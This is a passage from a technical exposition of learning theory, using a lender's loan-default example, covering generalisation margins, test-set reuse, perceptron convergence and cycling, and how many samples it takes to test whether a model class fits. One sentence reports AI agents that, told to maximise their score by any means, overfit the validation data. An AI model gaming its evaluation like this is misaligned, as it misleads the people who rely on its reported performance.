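This bound has a worse constant. For 8-leaf trees over 20 numeric features, 10,000 records give a margin of 29 points, and the lender would need about 590,000 to reduce it to 4.3. When a class is finite, counting its members usually gives a smaller margin. Halfspaces over her 20 yes/no answers have a VC dimension of 21, which gives a margin of 37 points. But only 2^20 combinations of answers exist, so the lemma also limits the number of different halfspaces on them, and a union bound over those halfspaces gives a margin of 11 points.

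More careful proofs remove the factor ln n. The MIT notes state that the sample size for uniform convergence lies between two constant multiples of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

In the realizable case, the number of examples needed grows roughly like d/ε instead. The notes also state that a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The readable-looking rules based on sin(ωx) therefore have no sample size that works for every distribution.

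### Why the sample must grow with the VC dimension

The training-data check depends on the class of models, and a better proof could not remove that dependence. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) argue this from a class that shatters 2m points. The distribution puts equal weight on these points and none elsewhere, and a separate fair coin toss sets each point's label. Whatever the labels, some model in the class fits them all, so this is the realizable case.

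A learner sees m examples, so at least m of the points are missing from its sample. The tosses were independent, so the labels it has seen give no information about the others, and any prediction on a missing point is wrong with probability 1/2. The missing points carry at least half the weight, so the true error averages at least 1/4. Since this is an average over all labellings, at least one labelling must give the learner that much error.

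Making some borrower types much rarer than others shows how the sample size depends on the tolerance. The lender's trees shatter some set of 20 borrower types. Suppose one of these types makes up 99% of borrowers and the other 19 share the remaining 1% equally. After 1,900 records, each rare type still has a 37% chance of not having appeared, so if a coin toss sets each type's label, any learner's true error averages at least 0.18%. For the same 1,900 records, the guarantee for a tree with no training mistakes is 1.9%, about ten times the error that this example forces.

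Noisy labels make learning slower still. Suppose the 20 types are equally common, and a coin toss again decides whether each type defaults with probability 52% or 48%. In 10,000 records each type appears about 500 times, and the majority outcome among those 500 is the less likely one about 19% of the time. Choosing the wrong outcome adds 4 percentage points to the error on that type, so every learner's error is on average about 0.7 points higher than the best tree's. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) shows that lower limits derived from distributions on a shattered set are the same for every class with the same VC dimension, whatever its models look like.

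None of this affects the check on fresh records. It works for a lookup table as well as for a tree, and in the coin-toss example it would show that the learner has failed.

### Reusing the test records

Test records are fresh only the first time they are used. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans for a link with acne, colour by colour, until one passes the usual 5% significance threshold. If the lender writes down 100 trees before she opens the test data and then picks the one that does best, the union bound over 100 models covers her choice, and the margin rises only from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

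Revising a model in response to its test results is riskier. Suppose repayment is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, and an analyst writes 900 rules that guess at random. He scores each rule on the 10,000 test records, reverses those that got fewer than half right, and combines all 900 by majority vote. Each rule is now right on about 50.4% of the test records on average. The majority vote errs on only about 41% of them, but its true error is still 50%. For 901 models written down in advance, the margin would be 2.3 points. That margin doesn't apply to the vote, because the analyst used the test results to decide which rules to reverse.

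Restricting the model to a readable class limits this damage. If the lender revises her tree a thousand times against the same 10,000 records but always stays within the class of 8-leaf trees, the margin for the whole class still holds. Her margin widens from the 1.4 points that fresh data would give to 4.3 points, but no further.

Restricting what the person or program making the revisions learns from each test also limits the damage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents search for good models and told them only whether each attempt beat the best so far. The model then depends on the test data only through a string of yes/no answers, so a union bound over the possible strings is enough. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points by the seventh improvement, when there are about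 14 million possible strings.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a program that repeatedly modifies a classifier. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under other schemes for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The share was 0% when the program received only the identity of the winning change and the test allowed for every possible history of decisions. The final classifiers from this scheme were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative's accuracy.

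In practice, reusing test data has often done less harm than the worst case suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which participants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, but the final ranking depended on a separate set used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) used 36,000 trained models to compare choosing settings on test data with choosing them on separate validation data. On two image benchmarks, both methods picked an equally good model in more than 40% of runs, almost always the same one. For most model types, the average advantage from using the test data was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings of models barely changed.

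The competitions are better evidence about repeated revision, because Fregonara and colleagues drew their 30 candidate settings per run at random, without looking at earlier scores. Neither result rules out overfitting by someone who deliberately exploits the data. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

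### Records that are not independent

Langford calls independence the only assumption in his model that nobody can verify. In his rain example, days far apart are roughly independent, but consecutive days are not. Loans can be dependent too. If the 10,000 test records come from 2,000 borrowers with five near-identical loans each, the lender effectively has 2,000 records, and the margin is 3.0 points instead of 1.4. A random split can also put some of a borrower's loans in the training data and the rest in the test data, so a model that has memorised the borrower looks accurate on records that aren't really new. Keeping all of each borrower's loans on the same side of the split prevents this.

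Shared causes are harder to handle. If all the loans date from one boom year, they reflect a single state of the economy, and a million more from that year would not show how the tree performs in other years. The formulas would still give a tiny margin, because n is the number of records regardless of how they arose.

### A class chosen after looking at the data

The union bound holds only if the lender fixes M, and the models it counts, before she sees the training records, which is why Dziugaite and colleagues require the standard for readability to be fixed before then too. Suppose instead that someone memorises the records in a lookup table, then declares that table the only readable model and sets M = 1. The table makes no mistakes on the records, so the formula would limit its true error to 0.03%, even if the labels were coin tosses and the true error were close to 50%. The proof fails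 at its first step, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model that would have been the same whichever records were drawn.

Milder versions of this mistake are easy to make without noticing. If a lender raises her cap from 8 leaves to 12 after seeing a poor fit, she has to count the 12-leaf trees, which brings the margin to 5.3 points. If she started with 400 possible questions and kept the 20 that best separated the defaulters in her records, she has to count the trees that could be built from all 400, and the margin for 8 leaves is again about 5.3 points. The guarantee still holds if an expert looks at the fitted trees and rejects those that seem implausible, provided that every tree he could have accepted belongs to a class fixed in advance and the lender uses the margin for that whole class.

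If nobody can name such a class, the lender can use separate records to decide what counts as readable. With 2,000 records for that decision and 8,000 for training, the margin for 8-leaf trees is 4.8 points. Dziugaite and colleagues do not settle what happens when the standard of readability depends on the training sample. They suggest that a guarantee might still hold if small changes to the sample changed the set of readable models only slightly, but they do not prove one. A lender in that position can still finish her tree and test it once on fresh records, because that check does not depend on how she chose the class.

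## Using the perceptron to see whether a linear rule fits

Checking a finished model on fresh records gives its error, but does not show whether another model in the class would have fitted better, or even perfectly. For halfspaces, one way to find out is to run the perceptron algorithm, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. It searches for a halfspace that classifies every labelled example correctly.

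### The algorithm

The algorithm stores a list of weights, w, with one weight for each feature. Every example gets an extra feature that always equals 1, and the weight on that feature replaces the threshold. Let x be a borrower's list of features, and let y be +1 if she defaulted and −1 if she repaid. Her score, w·x, is the sum of her features, each multiplied by its weight.

1. Set all the weights to zero.
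2. Take the next record and compute w·x.
3. If y(w·x) is positive, the score has the right sign, so leave the weights alone. Otherwise count a mistake and replace w with w + yx.
4. Return to step 2, going through the records in turn, and stop after a full pass without a mistake.

Each correction moves the score of the current record in the right direction, but it can spoil the scores of others.

Suppose four borrowers each say whether they have missed a payment and whether they have other debts. A yes counts as +1 and a no as −1. The borrower who answered no to both repaid, and the other three defaulted. The first pass goes as follows.

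| Features x | Outcome y | Score w·x | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, −1) | +1 | −1 | (0, 2, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | +1 | −2 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 1) | +1 | 3 | (1, 1, 1) |

The algorithm makes no mistakes on the second pass, so it stops with the weights (1, 1, 1). The resulting rule predicts default for anyone who answers yes at least once.

### The convergence theorem

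If some halfspace separates the two groups, the algorithm must stop. Albert Novikoff published the best-known proof in 1962, though *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) traces the first proof to Seymour Papert in 1961.

Suppose that no example is longer than R, and that some weight vector u of length 1 satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example. Every example then lies on the correct side of u's boundary, at least γ away from it. (Lengths and distances include the extra feature.) By the theorem, the algorithm makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of the order of the examples or how often they repeat.

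The proof follows two quantities as the mistakes accumulate. Each correction adds yx to w, so it raises u·w by y(u·x), which is at least γ. After k mistakes, u·w is therefore at least kγ. The same correction changes the squared length of w by

2y(w·x) + ‖x‖².

The first term is zero or negative, because the algorithm only corrects w when y(w·x) is not positive. The second is at most R². After k mistakes, the length of w is therefore at most R√k. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed the length of w, and so

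kγ ≤ u·w ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√k.

Dividing by γ√k and squaring gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes if the margin is 0.1 and at most a million if it is 0.001. In the example with four borrowers, R is √3 and the margin is 1/√3, so the limit is 9 mistakes, and the algorithm made 3.

The limit does not depend on the number of features, which is why *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) relies on the theorem. No deterministic algorithm can improve on the limit in general. Kakade's *Perceptron Lower Bound & The Winnow Algorithm* shows this using 1/γ² examples, each with a 1 in a different feature and zeros elsewhere. For every possible labelling of these examples, some halfspace has margin γ. An adversary can therefore wait for each prediction and declare it wrong, which forces 1/γ² mistakes.

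Murphy and colleagues proved the theorem in Coq, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, proved it in another proof checker with 208 lines of code. That proof assumes exact arithmetic, but most software rounds its numbers.

### What a run proves

If the algorithm stops, its weights fit the sample, and anyone can confirm this by computing the scores, without trusting the program that found the weights. Murphy and colleagues therefore paired a fast, unverified C++ program that searches for weights with a verified checker that accepts or rejects them.

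If the algorithm is still running, what the lender can conclude depends on the margin. With R = 1, a 101st mistake proves that no halfspace separates these records with a margin of 0.1. The first half of the proof gives a sharper test, because kγ ≤ ‖w‖ means that no halfspace can have a margin greater than ‖w‖/k. The lender can compute this bound at any point in the run. For the four borrowers, it is √3/3 after the third mistake. The weights (1, 1, 1) achieve exactly that margin, so no halfspace separates the four with a larger one.

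The number of mistakes alone, however large, does not rule out a halfspace with a still smaller margin. Even after a billion mistakes, a lender who does not know how small the margin might be cannot tell whether the next correction will be the last. Bryant and colleagues therefore call the perceptron a semi-decision procedure, meaning that it stops if and only if the data are separable.

For yes/no features, there is a limit on the perceptron's mistakes even without a known margin, but it is too large to be useful in practice. In *The Perceptron Algorithm*, Sundgot and Gulliksen prove a limit that comes to about 4 × 10^32 mistakes for 20 features coded as 1 and 0. At a billion corrections a second, a computer would need more than 10^16 years to reach it.

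### Records that no halfspace separates

Suppose the fourth borrower, who answered yes twice, had repaid. Her score of 3 would be a mistake, and the correction would subtract (1, 1, 1) from the weights, returning them to (0, 0, 0). The algorithm would then repeat the same four corrections forever.

The perceptron's return to an earlier set of weights proves that no halfspace fits the records, because the corrections made in between add up to zero. If a weight vector u gave every record a score with the right sign, y(u·x) would be positive for each correction yx, and so would the total. But that total is the dot product of u with the sum of the corrections, so it must be zero.

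*Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) points out that the usual warning, that the perceptron never converges on inseparable data, omits a stronger result, the cycling theorem, which Block and Levin proved in 1970. As Harks (2026) states it in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications*, for any finite set of inseparable examples there is a number M such that the weight vector never exceeds its starting length by more than M, whichever misclassified example the algorithm corrects at each step. He also proves a version for programs that try to correct the worst-scored example but sometimes misjudge which one it is. If the misjudgement never exceeds a fixed amount, the weights stay bounded, and the bound grows at most linearly with that amount.

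If all the features are whole numbers, so are the weights, and only finitely many whole-number weight vectors fit within a bounded length. On inseparable records, the algorithm must therefore eventually return to weights it had earlier. A program that stored every set of weights would eventually determine whether the records are separable, though this could take an enormous amount of time. Block and Levin's proof gives no value for M. Sundgot and Gulliksen found a formula, but it divides repeatedly by the sines of the smallest angles between the examples and the spaces that other examples span, so M can be huge when some of those angles are tiny.

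Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, avoids the wait. The lender asks a solver for weights that satisfy

y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every record.

Having 1 on the right-hand side doesn't exclude any rule that separates the records, because she can multiply the rule's weights by a large enough number. With 20 features and 10,000 records, there are 10,000 inequalities in 21 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can handle quickly. If no solution exists, the solver can prove this by returning a non-negative multiplier for each record, not all zero, such that the multiples of yx add up to zero. This means some weighted average of the defaulters equals a weighted average of the repayers, as in the proof that halfspaces cannot shatter n + 2 points. For the four borrowers, every multiplier is 1.

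This proof need not involve many records. By Kirchberger's theorem, if no halfspace over n features separates a set of points, then none separates some n + 2 of them. For the lender's 20 features, that is 22 borrowers. In real loan data, a defaulter and a repayer who gave identical answers will often be enough. The lender would then want the halfspace with the fewest mistakes, which is much harder to find when labels are noisy.

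If the solver finds no linear rule that fits, then no scorecard over the same features fits either, since scorecards are halfspaces. Finding a linear rule does not guarantee a scorecard, because the solver may return 21 long decimals.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The example of four borrowers whose outcome depends on whether their two answers agree is the simplest case of a limit that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied a more powerful machine than a halfspace over the raw answers, one whose features could be any yes/no functions of the inputs, as long as each feature depended on only a limited number of them. The order of such a machine is the largest number of inputs that any one feature depends on.

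Minsky and Papert proved that deciding whether the number of yeses among n answers is even requires order n, meaning that at least one feature must read all n answers. If a weighted sum of features that each read at most k answers could decide this by its sign, then so could the average of that sum over every reordering of the answers, because reordering doesn't change the number of yeses. This average depends only on the number of yeses, t, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. Its sign must alternate as t goes from 0 to n in steps of 1, so it has at least n roots, and k must be at least n.

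Even if the lender adds a feature for each of the 190 pairs of answers, a linear rule can't compute whether the number of yeses among all 20 is even, and more records or a longer training run won't help. Minsky and Papert also showed that, to decide whether a figure is connected, a linear rule needs features that combine more pixels as the picture grows.

These results concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Networks with more layers can compute both functions, but the convergence theorem does not cover their training, which is one reason the theorem is of little use for large networks. Many people later blamed the book for a decline in neural-network research. In the 1988 edition, which Murphy and colleagues quote, Minsky and Papert replied that progress had already stalled for lack of adequate theory.

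### Readable rules that are slow to find

A scorecard with small whole-number points is easy for the perceptron to learn. The loan scorecard described earlier has seven conditions and predicts default at 11 points or more. Setting the threshold at 10.5 leaves every borrower at least half a point away from it. Servedio (2002), in *Perceptron, Winnow, and PAC Learning*, states the convergence theorem in a form that applies directly to such rules. If each condition is a feature coded as 1 or 0, the limit is

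(7 + 1) × (61 + 10.5²) / 0.5² = 5,480 mistakes,

where 7 is the number of conditions and 61 is the sum of the squares of their points. The limit is the same for a thousand borrowers or a billion.

Some short rule lists are far harder. Suppose a list runs from question 20 down to question 1, and the first yes decides the prediction. A yes to question 20 means default, a yes to 19 means repayment, and the predictions keep alternating from there. If every answer is no, the prediction is default. *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* calls this kind of rule ODD-MAX-BIT, and a person could apply it in seconds.

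The list is also a halfspace, but its weights have to be large. A borrower who says yes to question 19 and to every even-numbered question below it should repay, so the weight on 19 must outweigh those on 18, 16 and so on down to 2 combined. A borrower who says yes to question 20 and to every odd-numbered question from 19 down to 3 should default, so the weight on 20 must outweigh the weights on those questions combined. The same holds further down the list. If the weights are whole numbers, their absolute values must be at least the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The twentieth is 6,765.

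With answers coded as 1 and 0, each mistake changes a weight by at most 1. The perceptron therefore makes at least 6,765 mistakes before it fits the list. A sample of 21 borrowers is enough for this argument, with one borrower for each of the 20 questions and one who answers no to every question. With 100 questions and 101 borrowers, the perceptron makes more than 3.5 × 10^20 mistakes.

This slowness comes from treating the list as a halfspace. A program that looks for a list directly can find one quickly. It searches for an answer that only defaulters or only repayers gave, makes that the next rule, removes the borrowers it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. If any list of single-answer rules fits the records, this procedure finds one.

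Anthony and Shawe-Taylor (1993), in *Using the Perceptron Algorithm to Find Consistent Hypotheses*, used small samples that determine a rule to prove that the perceptron is not, in general, an efficient way to fit one. Minsky and Papert had found a set of yes/no examples that forces the weights to grow like the Fibonacci numbers, and conjectured that no other set would force faster growth. Sundgot and Gulliksen disproved this by constructing sets for which the weights grow faster than any exponential. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) notes, however, that whole-number weights of size 2^O(n log n) are enough for every halfspace over n yes/no features.

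How quickly the perceptron learns also depends on the training distribution. Servedio proves that if all combinations of answers are equally likely, the perceptron learns alternating lists efficiently to any fixed accuracy. Few combinations then lie close to the boundary, so most corrections make substantial progress. The 21 borrowers are hard for the perceptron because they all lie close to the boundary.

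### From the sample to the distribution

With very many features, a halfspace that fits the sample may still do badly on other borrowers, but a wide margin still gives a guarantee about its error on them. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, derive this guarantee from the number of mistakes the perceptron makes, using Helmbold and Warmuth's method for turning any algorithm that makes few mistakes into one with low true error.

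Suppose some halfspace separates the whole training distribution with a margin of 0.1, and R = 1. The perceptron then makes at most 100 mistakes, however many records it sees and however many features they have. We start a single pass through 10,000 records, stop at a random point between the start and the end, and keep the current weights. A fresh borrower is then equivalent to the next record in the sequence, so the chance of mislabelling her is the expected number of mistakes on 10,001 records divided by 10,001. This is at most 100/10,001, or just under 1%.

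Freund and Schapire prefer to keep every set of weights from the pass and let them vote, with more votes for those that lasted longer before a mistake. This doubles the guaranteed limit to 2%. They also quote a 1974 theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis about the final weights of a run that has converged. If the algorithm never made a mistake on a record, leaving that record out would not have changed the run, and the final weights would still have labelled it correctly. So if an average of only 60 of 10,000 records ever cause a correction across samples, the final rule's average true error is at most about 0.6%. In Freund and Schapire's experiments on handwritten digits, further passes kept improving accuracy, which they could not explain theoretically.

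These limits are averages over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can exceed them. They also weaken quickly if some records fall on the wrong side. Freund and Schapire prove that one pass makes at most ((R + D)/γ)² mistakes, where D² is the sum of the squared distances by which records fall short of the margin. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, a single record can fall short by up to 1.1, which raises the limit from 100 mistakes to 441. A hundred such records raise it to 14,400, which is vacuous for a sample of 10,000 because one pass can make at most one mistake per record.

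The lender doesn't need to assume anything about the margin if it counts the mistakes in a single pass. The algorithm predicts each record's label before using it, so each record is a fresh test of the current weights. For 10,000 records, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences shows with 95% confidence that the average true error of the rules used during the pass is at most 1.2 percentage points above the observed share of mistakes. If the pass produces 800 mistakes, the average true error is at most 9.2%, whether or not any halfspace fits the distribution. Deciding whether a halfspace fits is a separate task with its own lower limits on the number of examples.

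## Testing from samples whether the class fits the distribution

The lender needs a tester of the kind described at the start to find out whether any halfspace fits the training distribution, not just her 10,000 records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tester must accept if some model in the class is always right, and reject if every model in the class has a true error above ε.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron suggested in 1998 that testers could help people choose a class. If a few hundred records could show that no scorecard fits, the lender could switch to another class before paying for thousands more. Testing first helps only if it takes fewer examples than learning. The comparison below assumes at first that borrowers with the same answers always have the same outcome.

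### The simplest tester

The simplest tester accepts if some model in the class agrees with every example, and rejects otherwise. For halfspaces, the linear program described earlier does this. This tester has one-sided error, meaning it never rejects a class that fits. Chen and colleagues note that no other tester working from random examples has this property. If some model agrees with every example, that model may be the true rule, so a tester that never wrongly rejects has to accept.

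Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, compare the difference between one-sided and two-sided testers to the difference between proof and evidence. A one-sided tester needs proof that no model fits before it rejects. A two-sided tester can reject on strong evidence, so it might need fewer examples, but it risks being wrong.

By the same union bound, the simplest tester needs at most about 3,600 examples for the lender's 8-leaf trees when ε is 1% and δ is 5%. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms) proves that on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples are enough for a class of VC dimension d. Learning a model from the class takes between d/ε and (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples, up to constants, according to *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (Ferreira Pinto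 and Harms, 2024). The simplest tester therefore never needs many more examples than learning does.

The lender can also test by learning, as Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable Testing*. She trains a model from the class as if the class fitted, then measures the model's error on roughly 1/ε fresh records. If the error is too high, she rejects the class. This method has two-sided error, because an unlucky training sample can produce a bad model even when a good one exists.

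### Halfspaces

Chen and colleagues proved in August 2026 that testing and learning halfspaces over n features both need on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and that the simplest tester achieves this. The best earlier lower bound was smaller by a factor of log n, so a two-sided tester might have needed fewer examples than features. A one-sided tester could not do so on typical numeric data, because halfspaces can produce every labelling of n + 1 points in general position.

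The proof uses a construction that Chen and colleagues call "lock and key". It compares two sources of records, one that a halfspace fits and one that no halfspace comes close to fitting. In both, each record starts with random answers to n questions, coded as 1 and −1, and a label chosen by coin toss. Each source also has a secret key, a list of n numbers drawn at random between 0 and n³.

The first source multiplies each answer by the matching number in the key, adds up the results, rounds the total down and adds the label. It then stores this whole number in binary, using a few extra yes/no features. Suppose the key is (4.3, 2.5, 1.1) and the answers are (1, −1, 1). The total is 2.9, which rounds down to 2, so the source stores 3 if the label is 1 and 1 if the label is −1. Anyone with the key can subtract 2.9 from the stored number, which gives 0.1 or −1.9, and read the label from the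 sign. The sign is always right because rounding changes the total by less than 1. Reading a binary number and subtracting the total are both weighted sums, so a halfspace can do the whole calculation.

The second source replaces each label with an unrelated coin toss, so the features carry no information about the label and every halfspace is wrong half the time.

A tester given a stored 3 with the label 1 cannot determine which source produced it. The first source produces this record with the key above. The second produces it with the key (6.3, 2.5, 1.1) and a hidden toss of −1, because the total is then 4.9, which rounds down to 4, and 4 − 1 = 3. Each further record adds one equation that the altered key must satisfy, but the key has n numbers to adjust. If there are far fewer than n records, a solution almost always exists, and it changes each number by no more than a constant. The original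 numbers range up to n³, so the altered key is almost always just as likely as the original. The two sources therefore produce nearly the same distribution of samples.

To account for the tolerance ε, one assigns probability 1 − ε to a single uninformative input. Only a fraction ε of the records is then informative, so the tester needs 1/ε times as many.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this proof after the researchers asked it to brainstorm and then pursue its most promising idea. They needed a few more rounds to correct errors. When another member of the team tried a similar process, the model found a different and more tedious proof. The team's own proof uses elementary trigonometry but applies only to numeric features, while the model's proof also covers yes/no features.

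The proof of the matching upper bound uses Kirchberger's theorem, which says that if no halfspace fits a sample, then no halfspace fits some subset of at most n + 2 of its examples. Suppose every halfspace has error at least ε against the true rule f, and consider a learner that chooses from the halfspaces and f. If a halfspace fits the sample, the learner returns the one with the widest margin, which is determined by at most n + 1 of the examples. Otherwise it finds at most n + 2 examples that rule out every halfspace, and returns f. By a general theorem about learners whose answer depends on so few examples, on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples bring the learner's true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When that happens, the learner must have returned f, because no halfspace is that accurate, and so the sample contains examples that rule out every halfspace.

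The lender has only 20 features, so a test that needs fewer records would help her little. For someone with 20,000 features and a few hundred records, the theorem rules out a reliable test unless they know something about the distribution.

### Lower VC dimension

The VC dimension alone does not determine how many examples testing needs. Suppose a class contains every rule that predicts default for all currently bankrupt borrowers, whatever it predicts for the rest. The class can label the 2^19 combinations of answers for non-bankrupt borrowers in any way, so its VC dimension is 524,288. But a tester only has to look for a bankrupt borrower who repaid. If every rule in the class errs on more than 1% of borrowers, then more than 1% of borrowers are bankrupt and repaid, and 300 records will include one with 95% probability. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron gave a general form of this example,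 in which the VC dimension for n yes/no features is of order 2^n but testing takes only on the order of 1/ε examples.

Blais and colleagues therefore pair the VC dimension with the lower VC dimension, the largest k for which the class shatters every set of k points. The VC dimension requires the class to shatter only one set of k points. One can measure both within a chosen set S of possible inputs. For halfspaces over all numeric inputs, the lower VC dimension is only 2, because halfspaces cannot shatter three points on a line. If S contains more than n + 1 points, all in general position, both dimensions are n + 1.

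The proof of a lower bound labels the points of S by coin toss and considers a distribution over some of them. If the distribution covers no more points than the lower VC dimension, some model in the class fits any labelling, so the tester must accept. If it covers several times as many points as the VC dimension, the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that the class can match or nearly match only a tiny share of the possible labellings, so the tester must almost always reject. The tester can therefore distinguish a distribution that covers few points from one that covers many, even with random labels. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species from a sample of animals. Distinguishing few from many, when there may be up to N points, takes on the order of N/log N examples.

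If both dimensions equal d on a set S of at least 5d points, testing needs at least on the order of d/log d examples for a small fixed ε. If the lower dimension is a somewhat smaller L, the bound becomes L²/(d log d).

A union of k intervals is a rule about one numeric feature, such as "predict default for ages 18 to 25 and 60 to 70". Such rules shatter any 2k ages, because each pair of neighbouring ages needs at most one interval. They cannot shatter 2k + 1 ages, because labels that alternate, starting with default, need k + 1 intervals. Testing therefore takes at least on the order of k/log k examples.

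When borrowers differ only in income, the prediction of a decision tree with k questions about numeric features can change at most k times as income rises. Such trees therefore shatter every set of k + 1 of these borrowers but no larger set, so the bound is again k/log k. With yes/no features, trees with k leaves shatter every set of k distinct borrowers, as described earlier, but their VC dimension may be somewhat larger, so the bound is k/(log k · log log k). These results don't specify the constants, so they don't give a specific bound for an 8-leaf tree. They do show that, at least for numeric features, testing can't require far fewer samples than learning as the number of questions grows.

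### Classes that are cheaper to test than to learn

Some classes can be tested with fewer examples than it takes to learn them, by the factor of log d in the general bound. Suppose a rule is a blocklist that predicts default for at most k particular applicants and repayment for everyone else. Learning the list takes on the order of k/ε examples, and so does the simplest tester. *Optimal Support Size Testing* (Wang, 2026) proves that a two-sided tester needs only on the order of k/(ε log k). The tester counts how many listed applicants appear once, how many appear twice and so on, and uses polynomials to infer from these counts how many more it has not seen, without reconstructing the list. The practical value is doubtful, because the published tester uses the polynomials only when the list has more than about 10^444 entries, though Wang did not try to optimise the constants.

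A larger saving is possible for juntas, which are rules that depend on only k of the n features. To rule out one choice of k features, a tester needs two borrowers who gave the same k answers but had different outcomes. The k answers sort borrowers into 2^k groups. As with shared birthdays, a pair from the same group is likely to appear after about √(2^k) records, long before every group has a member. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose the features, Beretta and colleagues proved that testing takes on the order of

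(√(2^k log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k)) / ε

examples, whereas learning takes on the order of (2^k + log C(n, k))/ε. For 20 relevant features out of 100, and ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε, that is about 7,100 for testing and more than a million for learning.

In this case no two-sided tester does better than the simplest one. If the rule is a junta, the same number of examples is enough to find a set of k features on which some rule is nearly always right. The lender can use this test as a first check on her trees. An 8-leaf tree uses at most 7 of the 20 answers, so if no rule based on 7 answers fits, no 8-leaf tree does either. Passing the test doesn't show that an 8-leaf tree fits, because the rule that fits might be an arbitrary table with 128 entries.

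Monotone rules are another exception. In a monotone rule, each yes is a warning sign, and changing a no to a yes can never turn a prediction of default into one of repayment. A scorecard with only positive points works this way. With 20 questions, the VC dimension of the class of all monotone rules is 184,756, the number of ways to answer yes to exactly 10. A tester looks for a defaulter and a repayer who had all of the defaulter's warning signs. Blais and colleagues show that, with n questions, on the order of √(2^n)/ε examples are enough to find such a pair if every monotone rule errs on more than a share ε of cases. For 20 questions, √(2^n) is 1,024.

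| Class | VC dimension | Order of examples needed to test, for a small fixed ε |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces over n features | n + 1 | n |
| Unions of k intervals | 2k | at least k/log k |
| Trees with k questions, numeric features | at least of order k | at least k/log k |
| Trees with k questions, n yes/no features | between orders k and k log n | at least k/(log k · log log k) |
| Blocklists of at most k inputs | k | k/log k |
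| Juntas on k of n features | at least 2^k | √(2^k log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k) |
| Monotone rules over n yes/no features | of order 2^n/√n | at most 2^(n/2) |

### Assumptions about the inputs

These testers all work for any distribution of inputs. If the features are independent standard Gaussians, about √n examples are enough to test for a halfspace, up to logarithmic factors.

The tester takes every pair of records, multiplies their labels by the dot product of their feature vectors, and averages the results. If half the labels are positive, the expected value is 2/π, or about 0.64, for a halfspace and lower for any other rule; for coin-toss labels it is 0. With n features, a single dot product varies by about √n, but m records provide about m²/2 pairs, so the noise in the average is about √(2n)/m. With 10,000 features, 1,000 records reduce the noise to 0.14, which is enough to tell a halfspace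 from coin tosses. A one-sided tester would need at least 10,002 records before it could reject anything.

Harms (2018), in *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions*, extended the √n result to unknown distributions that look the same from every direction. But Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, point out that no finite sample can establish that inputs are Gaussian. They also prove that √n examples are no longer enough if the variance may differ between directions by even 1%. Testing then takes at least on the order of n^(2/3) examples for a small enough ε. Their hard case stretches the data slightly at right angles to the boundary, which raises the average over pairs, and adds wrong labels near the boundary, which lower it again. Detecting the stretch would take on the order of n examples.

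A tester could instead be allowed a third answer, "abstain", when the inputs don't look as expected. It must not abstain when the assumption holds, and whenever it accepts or rejects, the usual guarantee applies under any distribution. For halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues show that this too takes at least on the order of n^(2/3) random examples. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to improve their results, it produced an argument that the tester actually needs on the order of n examples, which would remove testing's advantage over learning. They had not checked the argument and list the claim as a conjecture.

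The third answer works better for rules that join yes/no conditions with "and". Testing such rules takes on the order of log n examples if all combinations of answers are equally likely, and roughly n without any assumption. Chen and colleagues show in *Testable Testing* that a tester that can abstain also needs only on the order of log n. Fewer examples are enough because long rules hardly matter when all combinations are equally likely. Seven conditions would then all hold for fewer than 1% of borrowers, so a tester with a 1% tolerance can ignore rules that long. However, real borrowers' answers are correlated, so the tester may abstain, which would leave the lender no better informed.

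### Noisy labels

Testing for a perfect fit is of little use with real loan data. If two borrowers give identical answers and only one defaults, the simplest tester rejects every class, including the unrestricted lookup table. The lender instead needs to know the lowest error that a model in the class can achieve.

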